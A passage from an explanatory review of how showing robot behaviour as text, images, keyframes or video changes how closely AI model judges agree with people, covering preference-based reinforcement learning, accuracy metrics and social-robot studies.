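# How text, image and video formats change AI judges' agreement with people about robot behaviour

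## How robot behaviour is shown to a model judge and how agreement is scored

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. A program called the policy picks the robot's actions, a reward function scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the score. The reward function is usually the hard part. To train a robot arm to open a door, an engineer has to define what counts as opening it well in terms of distances and positions. If the formula is careless, the arm can learn to score highly without opening the door.

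Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces a reward formula with one learned from comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one-to-two-second video clips and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the policy on it. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 answers worked nearly as well as training on the tasks' real reward. People took three to five seconds per answer, which adds up to little time for one task but a lot for hundreds, so researchers have since tried replacing the person with an AI model. They usually use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. A language model that reads only text can also do the job if someone describes the robot's behaviour in words or numbers.

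The people in those experiments watched the clips. For a model judge, the researcher chooses the input format, which may be one picture, a dozen stills, a line drawn on a picture, columns of coordinates, or the whole video. How much this choice changes the judge's agreement with people depends on the task, the model, and what the researchers compared the judge with, since many of them asked no independent people.

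### From two trajectories to a trained policy

A trajectory records the states, actions and any camera frames from one stretch of robot behaviour. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a VLM in a typical training loop, although it reduces each trajectory to a single image. The policy runs for a while and the system stores the camera images. The system then draws two images at random and sends them to the VLM with a short text description of the goal. A first prompt asks the VLM to describe and compare the images, and a second asks it to turn that analysis into a preference label, which is 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better and −1 if the VLM detects no difference. The system discards the −1 pairs and uses the rest to train a reward model, a neural network that outputs a score. It then rescores all the stored experience with the new reward model, trains the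 policy further and repeats the process.

The fitting step uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. For trajectories A and B:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

R_A = r(s_1, a_1) + r(s_2, a_2) + … + r(s_T, a_T)

Here P(A ≻ B) is the predicted probability that the judge prefers A to B. At step t, s_t is the state, such as the positions of the arm and the door, and a_t is the action the robot takes. T is the number of steps, r is the reward model's score for one step, R_A and R_B are the total scores for trajectories A and B, and exp is the exponential function. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the formula from a simpler model in which every item i has a hidden strength p_i greater than zero and beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a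 score gives the formula above and lets the score be any number, positive or negative.

The predicted probability that A wins depends only on how far A's total exceeds B's. It is 50% when the totals are equal, 73% when A leads by 1 and 90% when A leads by 2.2. Training adjusts r to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Each pair adds a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the judge's choice. The penalty is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 2.30 if it was 10%, so a label that contradicts a confident prediction has a large effect on the reward model. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when the right answer is obvious.

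Each label covers a whole trajectory, so it doesn't indicate which of the T steps led to it. The judge and the policy can also work from different material. *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) has a VLM compare annotated pictures, then attaches each label to the underlying trajectories and trains the reward model on those. In such a setup, the format can affect the policy only by changing the labels.

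### One door, several formats

Meta-World is a collection of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, including opening a door. In an imaginary 100-step trajectory, the gripper moves towards the handle, drifts back a little, approaches it again and pulls the door open.

| Format | What the judge gets | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| State text | Numbers for every step: gripper position and opening, handle position and angle, commands to the arm | Exact positions, order, the backward drift | Anything without a variable of its own, such as which part of the door the gripper touches |
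| Written description | "The gripper approaches, hesitates, then pulls the door open" | The main events in order | Whatever the describer missed or misread |
| Single image | The last camera frame, with the door open | The outcome | The route, the hesitation, the time taken |
| Keyframes | Ten to twenty stills from start to finish | The main stages, visible contact | Movement between the stills |
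| Path overlay | The last frame with a line tracing the gripper's route | The outcome and the shape of the route | Depth, speed, the moment of contact |
| Video | All the frames, or a dense sample | Order, speed, visible contact | Forces, anything out of the camera's view, fine detail if the model shrinks the frames |
| Mixture | For example, the numbers and the stills together | What either one keeps | Brevity, and the two parts may point to different answers |

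Describing a robot's states in text takes many numbers. In *PRIMT*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ask a language model to generate a door-opening trajectory as 15 numbers at each of 100 steps, so a judge comparing two such trajectories would have to read 3,000 numbers. The paper also gives examples of what text and keyframes each miss, with GPT-4o as both the language model and the vision-language model (VLM). In one example, the gripper held the handle properly in trajectory A but pressed on the hinge side of the door in trajectory B. The language model, given coordinates, rated the two equal, while the VLM, given keyframes, picked A. In another, the arm opened the door in both trajectories, but in one it hesitated and slid backwards on the way. The language model detected the hesitation, but the similar-looking keyframes misled the VLM. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations,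 so the cases are weak evidence of how often either failure happens.

To make a path overlay, Singh and colleagues project the gripper's recorded positions onto the last frame and shade the line from bright yellow at the start to a darker tone at the end. The shading shows the order of events but not depth, so a gripper that passes in front of the handle can leave much the same line as one that touches it.

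A model can write the descriptions instead of a person. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), a VLM turns each video into a structured description of smoothness, continuity, task progress and visible contact, and the system then compares the videos using only these descriptions. If a description omits a collision, the comparison can't account for it, even though the system nominally judges video.

Format affected results before model judges existed. When Christiano and colleagues replaced clips with single frames on their simulated robotics tasks, results dropped sharply, and they estimated that single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons to match the clips. The labels in that test were computed, so no viewer could have misread a picture. At least part of the loss therefore came from comparing frames instead of clips, because two instants reveal less about a reward function than two stretches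 of movement do. A VLM that misreads its one image adds a second loss.

### Agreement with whom?

Researchers score judges against three different kinds of reference, and all three tend to go by the name "ground truth".

A human label is a preference or rating from a person who saw or read about the behaviour. It is the only one of the three that measures agreement with people directly, and it is also the scarcest. In *PRIMT*, Wang and colleagues collected human expert labels for 200 pairs of button-pressing trajectories for a side analysis, but took their main accuracy figures from a simulator. Who does the labelling also matters. In the 2017 experiments, contractors unfamiliar with the algorithm labelled most of the robotics tasks, but one of the paper's authors labelled two.

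A scripted label comes from the simulator. The benchmark's built-in reward function totals a score for each trajectory, and the label favours the one with the higher score. Most of this literature uses scripted labels because they are free and consistent, but engineers design the built-in reward for training, and it can favour a different trajectory from the one a viewer would choose. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large motor torques from their robotics rewards because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. On their Ant task, which uses a simulated walking robot, human labels trained a better policy than scripted ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour a robot that stood upright. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang and colleagues found that VLM labels also trained a better policy than scripted ones on Sweep Into, a task where the arm pushes a cube into a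 hole. They suspect this is because the built-in reward favours grasping the cube, which the task does not require. If they are right, some of the VLM labels counted as errors on that task were answers a sensible person would have given.

Even a purpose-built script involves judgement calls. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, ranked images by how close the object was to its goal and used the gripper's distance from the object only to break ties. They point out a difficult case, in which one arm has moved the object further but lost its grip, while another has a firm grip but has made less progress. People could reasonably disagree about which is better, but the script always ranks them the same way.

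The third kind of reference is a description written by the researchers. Wu, Zhang and Brandão (2026), in *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion*, generated several candidate paths through a simulated home and wrote a description for each that fitted only that path. The VLM then had to find the path that matched a given description. A right answer shows that the model can connect words such as "stay away from the window" to a line on a picture. A judge needs that skill, but such a test doesn't record which path people prefer. Chance accuracy also differs, because random guessing gets half of two-way comparisons right but only a quarter of questions with four candidate paths.

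### Right, wrong and undecided

Label accuracy is the share of the judge's labels that match the reference, but it depends on how undecided labels (the −1 in the loop above) are counted. Suppose a judge labels 100 pairs and gets 60 right and 15 wrong, leaving 25 undecided. Its accuracy is 80% on the 75 pairs it decided and 60% on all 100. Both figures are correct, so a reader who isn't told which one a paper reports could misjudge the accuracy by 20 points. If the same judge had been forced to guess at random on the 25 undecided pairs, its accuracy would have averaged 72.5%.

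Studies handle undecided pairs differently. Wang and colleagues in *RL-VLM-F* discard them before training but report them as a separate share when measuring accuracy. Müller and Kudenko leave them out of the accuracy figure but print the full counts, so a reader can calculate accuracy over all pairs. On a microwave-opening task, their VLM scored 75.3% on decided pairs, or about 71% on all 10,000 pairs. *PrefMoE* (2026) codes a tie as 0.5 and keeps it for training, which pushes the reward model towards giving the two trajectories equal total rewards. Christiano and colleagues treat ties the same way but drop pairs that people called incomparable. *R2S-Eval* does not allow ties.

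A judge can also raise its score on decided pairs by leaving the hard ones undecided. In the *RL-VLM-F* experiments, errors and undecided labels both became rarer as the gap in task progress between the two images widened. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on which pairs the researchers drew. Any format will score higher if most pairs are easy to tell apart, such as an open door and a shut one.

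When the judge gives ratings, or ranks whole policies, researchers often report the Spearman correlation instead. It compares two rankings of the same n items:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks, and the formula assumes no ties. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. Say people rank five door-opening policies and the judge agrees except for swapping the top two. Two items are each one place out, the squared differences sum to 2, and ρ is 0.9. That looks impressive, but five items can fall in 120 orders, and five of those orders score 0.9 or better, so a random ranking would do as well about 4% of the time. Nor can a reader convert Spearman into label accuracy. A judge that is right on only 60% of single comparisons may still rank policies well if it compares each pair of policies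 often enough for the errors to average out.

Sampling error matters more than most of these papers suggest. The best result on the navigation problems in Wu, Zhang and Brandão's test is 71.4%, on 126 items. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n independent items is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.714 × 0.286 / 126), or about 0.040. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it is 71.4% plus or minus 8 points, or about 63% to 79%. Two formats tested on separate sets of that size would need to differ by roughly 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. *Robometer* (2026) samples 500 pairs per dataset, which reduces the margin around a score of 75% to about 4 points.

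Testing both formats on the same items makes a difference easier to detect, because the researcher can count only the items where one format is right and the other is wrong. If one format alone is right on 20 items and the other alone on 8, that is decent evidence of a difference, even if their margins of error overlap. A large number of comparisons can make a score look more precise than it is. The 10,000 comparisons per task in Müller and Kudenko come from every pairing of 100 images, and on the Meta-World tasks those images come from only two trajectories. The margin-of-error formula would give about one point, which badly understates how much the score might change with two different trajectories.

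### Why better labels need not make a better policy

A format whose labels are 80% accurate may not train a better robot than one whose labels are 70% accurate, because the result also depends on the kind of errors in the labels.

Start with random ones. Suppose an ideal labeller prefers A to B with probability p, and each label flips at random with rate e. The recorded label favours A either because the labeller chose A and no flip occurred, or because the labeller chose B and the label flipped. Adding the two cases gives

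(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, this is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A is still preferred, but less strongly, and the reward difference that Bradley-Terry fits drops from about 2.2 to about 1.05. The same expression can be written as ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½), which shows that as long as e is below one half, every pair keeps its order and the preference probability only moves closer to ½. The reward model then needs more labels to learn the order.

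Müller and Kudenko ran this experiment on the door-opening task. They replaced the VLM with a scripted labeller, flipped its labels at set rates, and trained 20 policies at each rate. More accurate labels led to faster learning, with gains visible from 60% accuracy upwards. The policies eventually learned the task even when every label was wrong, because the method, potential-based reward shaping, keeps the task's own reward for success. It adds a bonus for moving from a lower-scoring state to a higher-scoring one, in a form that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, so bad labels can only slow learning. Plain preference-based learning has no separate reward for success, so the robot learns its goal from the labels alone, and bad labels can change that goal.

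Errors that always favour the same kind of behaviour can do more harm than random errors, even when the judges are equally accurate. Suppose two judges are each 80% accurate on door-opening pairs. One errs at random, while the other errs only because it prefers a robot that slams the door, which decides its label in a fifth of the pairs. Averaging over more labels reduces the effect of the first judge's errors but not the second's, because a reward model trained on the second judge's labels learns to reward slamming. A robot trained to maximise that reward can then slam the door in nearly every run, even though slamming affected only a fifth of the test pairs. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning, cautions that fitting rewards without knowing a labeller's systematic bias can lead to poor inference about the preferences behind the labels.

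Input formats are likely to cause systematic errors because each format leaves out the same information every time. If the camera angle hides the gap between gripper and handle, a judge that sees only final frames may mistake hovering for touching in every pair where the gripper hovers. Robots trained on judgements from two equally accurate formats can therefore behave quite differently.

Some direct evidence suggests that label accuracy is a poor guide to whether a learned reward will help. Müller and Kudenko also trained policies the *RL-VLM-F* way, using the learned score directly as reward on top of the success signal. On two Meta-World tasks, the labels came from the same 16-billion-parameter VLM. Its accuracy against scripted labels was 54.7% on window opening, barely better than chance, and 59.4% on button pressing. The learned reward helped on the window task and hindered training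 on the button task. This is the reverse of what label accuracy would predict, though two tasks prove little and the accuracy figures come from a separate sample of images.

Some systematic errors do cancel out. The same VLM favoured the second image in at least 80% of its labels on all four Meta-World tasks. If the system orders each pair at random, every behaviour benefits from this position bias equally often. Müller and Kudenko suggest that this kind of bias mostly pulls the learned scores closer together. If the system always put the newer trajectory second, the bias would consistently favour newer trajectories.

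### What else changes with the format

Few experiments compare two formats fairly. A fair comparison would use the same model, trajectories, prompt, number of queries and scoring reference for both formats, and change only how the behaviour is shown.

Sometimes the model changes along with the format. *Robometer* compares a general-purpose model given final frames with its own specially trained model given full videos, so the gap between them could come from the video, the training or both.

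Image resolution is easier to overlook. Packing a dozen stills into one picture makes each still small, and Wu and colleagues attribute that layout's poor results in their test to lost detail. They also found that shrinking the image lowered accuracy even when the layout stayed the same. A researcher who replaces one large picture with twelve small ones changes both the layout and the resolution.

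Using more queries can raise or lower a judge's agreement with people. Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote smooths out random errors, whatever the format. Showing each path in its own query also takes more calls, but it prevents the judge from comparing the paths side by side. Wu and colleagues suspect that this is why separate pictures did worse than a single shared one.

Finally, formats differ in the information they supply. State text gives the judge exact positions that no camera frame contains, and a path overlay uses the robot's recorded positions and the camera's settings, so both add measurements as well as changing the presentation. Single images can also differ in what they show. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang and colleagues made the robot transparent for most of the methods they ran on Meta-World tasks, including their own, so that the VLM would focus on the object.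 From such an image, a judge can tell how far a door has swung but not whether the gripper is on the handle.

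## Written descriptions against video frames in judging social robots

When a robot works among people, a judge has to consider more than whether the robot finished its task. The judge may also have to decide whether the robot should apologise for knocking something over or carry on. No simulator has a built-in reward for that, so studies of social robots usually compare models' judgements with people's.

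Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, reran three published user studies with language models in place of the participants. For one study, whose participants had watched videos, the researchers tested models once with written descriptions of the videos and once with frames from them. The models agreed with people much more closely when given the descriptions. They were early versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, so the numbers are out of date. The experiment is still useful because few studies give models the same social scenes in words and in pictures and compare both sets of answers with people's.

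### Sixteen scenarios in words

The original study had 186 participants and 16 videos in which a robot made a mistake, couldn't do what someone asked, or broke a social norm. Participants then rated six ways the robot could continue, on a scale from 1 to 5. It could apologise, explain why it had acted as it did, say what was happening, say what it would do next, ask for help, or continue without comment. Participants rated responses to a scene rather than comparing two trajectories, and nobody trained a robot on the ratings.

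Wachowiak and colleagues had run that study themselves and already had a short written description of each video. They gave GPT-4 one description and one possible response per query and asked for a number from 1 to 5. They did this before the ratings became public, so the models could not have memorised them.

For each response, the researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between GPT-4's and people's ratings across the 16 scenarios. It was 0.94 for asking for help, 0.89 for saying what was happening, 0.83 for apologising, 0.81 for explaining why, 0.78 for announcing the next action and 0.66 for continuing without comment. The average was 0.82, compared with 0.54 for GPT-3.5 and 0.42 for the largest Llama 2 model on the same descriptions.

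Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so it does not show a large difference in the ratings. GPT-4 rated two of the robot's responses (saying what was happening and announcing the next action) about 1.8 points higher than people did. It gave a 4 to many scenarios that people rated between 1 and 3. If a designer let the robot speak whenever GPT-4's rating passed 3, the robot would talk far more than people want, even though GPT-4 ranks the scenarios well.

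### The same scenarios in frames

For the video condition, the researchers took one frame every three seconds, or about one in 90 frames, for an average of eight per video. They gave these frames to GPT-4 with vision, together with a transcript of anything the robot or the people said, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The average correlation with people's ratings was 0.57, close to GPT-3.5's correlation when it used the written descriptions.

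They also asked the model to describe each video and checked the descriptions by hand. Half were correct. The model correctly described a robot knocking something over while trying to grasp it, an out-of-order sign, and a user smiling at a joke. When a robot moved its arm awkwardly or took a poor route, the model reported that the robot had succeeded and left out the inefficiency. It missed the rudeness of a robot that drove so close to people that they had to step out of its way. It described a picture of an empty box as a successful grasp, although the scene was meant to show that the item was missing. For some videos with little movement, it wrote that the dialogue was unrelated to the pictures.

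Mistakes like these change which response a judge considers appropriate. A robot that pushes between people who are talking might need to apologise, but a judge that sees only a robot reaching its destination has no reason to recommend an apology.

A rough calculation suggests that the model probably got something useful even from videos it described wrongly. Suppose it had judged the eight scenarios it described correctly as well as GPT-4 judged the written versions, and had guessed at random on the other eight. If its ratings had the same average and spread in both halves, the correlation would have been about 0.41, half of GPT-4's 0.82. The actual figure was 0.57. The transcripts may have helped, and a description can omit a clumsy route while getting the task and the outcome right. The descriptions also came from a separate prompt, so they are only a guide to what the model picked up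 when it was rating.

*Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) found a similar mismatch. A VLM described clips of people near a robot and proposed what the robot should do. An expert who had also helped annotate the project's data judged 65 of 108 descriptions (60%) correct, but judged the proposed actions correct more often.

### How far to trust the gap

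Sixteen scenarios are not many. A standard way to put an interval around a correlation r is to transform it with

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The transformed value has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), which for 16 scenarios is 1/√13, or 0.277. A correlation of 0.82 becomes 1.157. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.613 and 1.700, which transform back to an interval of about 0.55 to 0.94. The same steps for 0.57 give about 0.10 to 0.83, so the two intervals overlap a great deal.

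These intervals are only illustrative. The formula applies to one correlation, while 0.82 and 0.57 are each averages of six, which should make them more stable. They are less stable than averages of six independent results would be, because all six correlations come from the same 16 scenarios. The overlap between the intervals also makes the gap look less certain than it is, because both conditions used the same scenarios and human ratings. The proper method is to resample the 16 scenarios many times and recalculate the gap each time. Anyone could do this with the model outputs that Wachowiak and colleagues put online, but their paper gives only the average for the video condition and doesn't test the difference.

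Even if the gap is real, the input format may not explain all of it, because the two conditions used different models. The researchers gave the written descriptions to a text-only GPT-4 from June 2023 and the frames to a preview version with vision. Differences between models can be this large. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised the average correlation on the written descriptions by 0.28, slightly more than the 0.25 between descriptions and frames, although that was probably a bigger change of model. Prompt wording also mattered, since asking GPT-4 to think step by step about the written descriptions lowered its average correlation by 0.15. The researchers did not run the obvious control of giving the written descriptions to the version with vision.

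A bigger problem for the comparison is that a person had already watched the videos and written down what mattered. One description mentions "unnecessary and slow movements". Another has the robot driving between two people in conversation, "who then need to step back to make space". GPT-4 with vision missed these details. The text-only model was told that a movement was unnecessary and only had to decide what the robot should do next. The 0.82 therefore measures only social judgement, while the 0.57 also reflects perception. A working robot has nobody to write its descriptions, so the lower figure is the more realistic one for models of that time.

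Having a model write the description does not bring the same advantage. In *Agreeing to Interact in Human-Robot Interaction using Large Language Models* (2025), a VLM turned a camera image into text, and a language model then decided whether the person in it wanted the robot's attention. The VLM described one person who was walking towards the robot as "walking", and the language model took this to mean walking past. A model that received the image directly avoided that mistake, but its prompt mentioned that the robot's job was to assist people, and the model tended to interpret people who needed nothing as needing help. The test compared the models' answers with the person's actual situation, so it doesn't measure agreement with onlookers' ratings.

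The frame rate may explain some of the failures, since stills taken three seconds apart can miss a hesitation. Wachowiak and colleagues checked that they could still understand every situation from the frames, but they knew the videos well, and someone who hadn't seen them might have struggled. The frame rate is a less convincing explanation for the failure involving the empty box, which was visible in a still image.

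Later work with denser frames also suggests that sparse sampling was not the only obstacle. *SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 60 scenes of a robot driving through crowds. Each scene lasted 2.5 seconds and was sampled at four frames a second, twelve times the rate in the 2024 experiment. Numbered markers on the pedestrians and a bird's-eye map of their positions gave the models extra help in finding people. At least five people recruited online answered the same multiple-choice questions from the same pictures, covering where people were, how they were moving and whether they were reacting to the robot. Every model, including Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini, agreed with the human answers less than a simple rule-based program did. The questions were about understanding the scene, so the result can't show how well the models would have judged the robot's manners.

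Only one of the three studies in the 2024 paper had a video condition. In the other two, participants read short descriptions of behaviour, such as a robot nurse bringing a big present to a sick boy, so people and GPT-4 had the same format. For ratings of how desirable, intentional and surprising each behaviour was, the average correlation was 0.83, almost the same as the 0.82 from the experiment where people watched and GPT-4 read. The questions differed, so the match could be a coincidence, but it is consistent with the written summaries having kept most of what affected people's ratings.

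Even with good descriptions, GPT-4 mostly gave a behaviour the same score whether a robot or a human performed it, although people rated some behaviours differently in the two cases. Its correlations with the size of the difference in people's ratings were 0.64 for intentionality, 0.20 for desirability and 0.03 for surprise.

### Adding pictures to a transcript

No rerun of the 16-video experiment on newer models appears to have been published by October 2026, so nobody knows whether the gap between 0.82 and 0.57 has narrowed. The closest later studies instead start with a transcript of a conversation between a person and a robot and test whether adding pictures improves the model's judgement.

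For the *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected about 400 videos of people talking to Jibo, a tabletop robot that can turn and speak but has no arms. Three trained undergraduate assistants marked moments where the robot behaved well or made a social error, and the tests used only labels the annotators agreed on. Models received either the transcript alone or the transcript with images, normally 15 frames spread evenly across the segment. The researchers also had people do the same tasks and scored them against the same labels.

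| Task | GPT-4o, transcript | GPT-4o, with frames | GPT-4o-mini, transcript | GPT-4o-mini, with frames | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour, error or neither | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Error or no error | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Name at least one social skill involved | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Pick the reason for an error | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
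| Pick what the robot should have done | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.54 |

The pictures changed GPT-4o's accuracy by no more than three points on any of these tasks. They lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by six points on the three-way task, which is more than sampling error would usually produce on about 600 segments.

The three-way task is a poor test of whether format affects social judgement, because none of the 18 models Lee and colleagues tested did better than random guessing, which gets a third of the answers right. Half of the segments were errors, so a program that always answered "error" would have scored about 50%. A judge that cannot do the task from a transcript may not be able to use pictures either.

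The transcripts also contained most of the evidence. For the three-way task, the annotators based 81% of their labels on what someone said and 19% on what they could see. Many of the robot's failures in the 2024 videos were physical, such as a failed grasp or a bad route, whereas Jibo has no arms and cannot move around. Frames should matter more for Jibo when judging whether the person is still engaged, since about 60% of the engagement labels drew on visible behaviour. In one case, the user left the room and the robot carried on with its face-recognition step. Lee and colleagues do not report how much the frames helped on such segments alone.

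Weiner and Korpan (2026), in *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, repeated part of this test with Gemini Robotics-ER, a model that Google tuned for controlling robots. They gave it either the transcript alone or the transcript with one still frame, and kept the original scoring rules. With the frame, accuracy on the three-way task rose from 29.6% to 31.1%, while accuracy at naming a relevant social skill fell from 38.2% to 34.2%. They give no margins of error for these scores, and such small changes in opposite directions are weak evidence for any effect.

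Weiner and Korpan tried full video on five conversations. In two of them, video changed the verdict the model had given for both the transcript and the single frame, once from "neither" to good behaviour and once from good behaviour to an error. Five examples can show that video affects the answers, but not whether it makes them more accurate, and Weiner and Korpan draw no conclusion about accuracy. They also noticed that both Gemini Robotics-ER and GPT-4o-mini chose good behaviour too readily, much as GPT-4 had given generous ratings in 2024.

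Some judgements may need information that a transcript rarely contains. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) had five language models read 25 conversations between older adults and a talking robot, then rate how each person had felt. They compared the ratings with each person's own questionnaire answers, the most direct human reference in this group of studies. For enjoyment, the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.72. For comfort, they were negative for all five models, between −0.44 and −0.67. The models tended to rate people as more at ease in the conversations that those people had found stranger. This error is systematic, since random errors would have produced correlations near zero. Lockwood and colleagues think the models treated signs of engagement as signs of comfort.

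The researchers then added pictures of faces for one model, Claude Sonnet, and its ratings of enjoyment, comfort and the other questionnaire items barely changed. This is little evidence of what real images would do, because an image generator made the faces to match emotion labels that GPT-4o-mini had inferred from the conversations. The pictures therefore gave the model no independent evidence about how anyone had felt. The researchers also measured how much the ratings shifted, not whether they came closer to people's. In a small live trial, a robot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 received real camera images for three of its four participants. The participants rated the strangeness of the conversation at 3.5 out of 5 on average, and the robot rated it at 1.25.

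### What newer models get from video

Newer models do better with images and video, though none of the available tests is directly comparable to the 2024 one. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies* reports that 60% of descriptions were correct, up from 50% in 2024, but the clips were different. The 2024 figure was also based on only 16 descriptions, eight of them correct, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 75%.

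In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), 54 people and a VLM each chose between three or four paths drawn on pictures of a robot among pedestrians. The VLM answered 12 times per picture, and in most pictures its two most frequent choices matched the paths people favoured. This is a lenient test, because two random picks would include people's favourite path half to two-thirds of the time. The study did not test written descriptions for comparison.

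The task in *RobotEQ-Video* (Che, Lian and colleagues, 2026) was closer to the one GPT-4 had in 2024. Each model was given a short video from a robot's viewpoint and had to decide whether each of several possible actions was appropriate. Four students from a pool of eight who had passed a screening test labelled each video, and the researchers dropped actions on which the students disagreed. GPT-5.6-Luna scored highest of the 48 models, with 79.5 on an average of several measures of agreement with the students' answers. The human average was 86.9, and GPT-4o scored 73.2. So a current model given only video can come within about seven points of people on this kind of question, at least where people largely agree.

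The same study has some evidence that written descriptions still help. Many of its videos were synthetic, made by a video generator from text prompts. When the researchers gave Qwen3-VL, an open model, visual details from those prompts along with the videos, its performance improved. The added text played much the same role as the descriptions in 2024, because whoever wrote the prompt knew what the scene was supposed to contain. The improvement suggests that Qwen3-VL had not picked up all those details from the video alone.

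Che and colleagues compared formats directly, but only with human annotators, not with the models. The annotators judged actions from the action's wording alone, with one frame, or with the whole video. A frame helped compared with the wording alone, and the whole video helped more.

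## Pairs of single images judged by successive models

For many tabletop tasks, one image is enough to show how well a robot has done, for example whether the drawer is open or the ball is in the goal. The 2024 method *RL-VLM-F* relies on this, since its VLM compares single camera images. Researchers have since tried the same kind of image pair with other models. Comparing the results can show how much the labels depend on the model, because the format stays nearly the same. These studies measure accuracy against simulator rewards or labels that the researchers prepared, so they don't measure agreement with independent people.

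### From two images to one label

The method queries the VLM twice. In the first query, the VLM answers three questions in free text: what is in the first image, what is in the second, and whether they differ in terms of achieving the goal, such as opening the drawer. The second query includes the same questions and the VLM's answer, along with a request for the label. Only the goal description changes from task to task.

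The second query contains no images, and Wang and colleagues point out that a text-only language model could answer it. The label can therefore be based only on what the VLM wrote. If the VLM wrote that both drawers look shut, the second step cannot detect that one is open by two centimetres. Systems that describe a social scene before judging it have the same weakness. Here, though, the VLM has the goal and both images when it writes, so it is more likely to mention how the images differ.

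The extra step seems to have helped, since success was lower on three of the four tasks tested when Wang and colleagues asked for the label directly. Later methods change the procedure. Müller and Kudenko have the VLM describe the differences and give its label in a single reply, which saves computation but may reduce accuracy. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) keeps the separate analysis but has the VLM rate one image instead of comparing two. Singh and colleagues still compare two images but draw the gripper's path on each.

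Wang and colleagues used images instead of text for two reasons. First, soft objects are hard to describe in text. Their simulated cloth is a grid of 40 by 40 points, so writing out its shape takes 4,800 coordinates, and few people could tell from those numbers whether the cloth was neatly folded. Second, text descriptions depend on exact state readings, which a simulator has but a real robot often lacks. These reasons are sensible, but they did not compare the two formats. Their policies also used the simulator's readings to choose actions, so only the reward did without those readings.

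### Seven tasks with early VLMs

The 2024 experiments covered seven simulated tasks. In Cart Pole, a moving cart balances a pole. Open Drawer, Soccer and Sweep Into come from Meta-World. In Soccer, a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal, and in Sweep Into, it pushes a cube into a hole. Fold Cloth, Straighten Rope and Pass Water come from SoftGym, a simulator for soft materials and liquids. Pass Water requires moving a glass of water to a target without spilling.

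Google's Gemini-Pro labelled the images for six tasks. It did poorly on Fold Cloth, so the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4V for that task, and GPT-4V's labels trained a much better policy. They suspect that judging a crumpled cloth requires more complex visual reasoning. OpenAI's usage limits kept them from trying GPT-4V on the other tasks, so this was their only comparison of the two models.

Wang and colleagues checked the labels against scripted ones and sorted the pairs into ten groups by the difference in task progress. Correct labels outnumbered incorrect ones on every task. Labels tended to be better when the difference was larger, most clearly for Cart Pole, Open Drawer and Soccer. The results are shown in charts, without an overall percentage for each task.

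The pictures were also easier to judge than most robot footage. On the Meta-World tasks, the researchers started the gripper close to the object and moved the camera to put the object near the centre of the image. Together with the transparent robot, these changes removed much of what might confuse a VLM.

The resulting policies did well. On six tasks they matched or beat policies trained on scripted labels, and they fell short only on Fold Cloth. They also beat policies trained on three kinds of direct score on every task:

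- The VLM rated one image at a time from 0 to 1.
- CLIP, an older model that measures how well a picture matches a caption, compared each image with the goal.
- BLIP-2, a similar model, did the same.

The comparison with one-at-a-time ratings is the most useful of these, because it changes the format but keeps the VLM and the number of queries the same. On Open Drawer, the VLM probably rated most images 0, so the reward model learned to output 0 everywhere and the policy had no differences in reward to learn from. When shown two images together, the VLM can pick which of two barely open drawers is more open, even if it would rate both as failures.

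The learned rewards dipped many times along an expert trajectory. They peaked where the task was most complete on Open Drawer and Soccer, but not on Sweep Into. Yet on Sweep Into, training with VLM labels produced a better policy than training with scripted labels, so a good policy does not require a reward that rises steadily towards the goal.

### The same pairs, different models

*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) compared models more directly. It gave eight general-purpose VLMs, all from 2025 or earlier, 100 image pairs for each of ten tasks. Six of the tasks come from the 2024 study, with Fold Cloth left out. The other four are set in the video game Minecraft and involve no robot.

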